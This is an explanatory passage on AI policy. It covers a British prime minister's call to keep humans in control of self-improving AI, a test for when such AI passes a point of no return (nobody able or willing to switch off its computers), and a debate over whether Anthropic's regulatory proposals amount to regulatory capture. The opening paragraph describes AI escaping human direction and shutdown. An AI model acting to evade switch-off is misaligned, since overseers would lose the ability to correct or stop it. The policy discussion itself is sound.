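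In a speech on November 30, published as "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", the British prime minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that people must always keep control. By the test used here, self-improving AI would become a point of no return if nobody could switch off the computers it runs on, or if everyone who could had too much to lose by doing so. Until then, people would have lost direction of the research, but whoever ran the computers could restore it by switching them off.

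David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's December article "AI leaders beg". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Earlier, in June, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance.

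Sacks has a point, because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small one, and making every company wait would help the leaders stay ahead. That is a reason to write the rules carefully and to have people outside the leading companies write them. It doesn't affect whether the danger is real, since a company can benefit from a rule that is also needed. However, a government that could decide who may train powerful AI would itself have a great deal of power and might not want to give it up. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making the power expire on a set date and letting courts review how officials use it.
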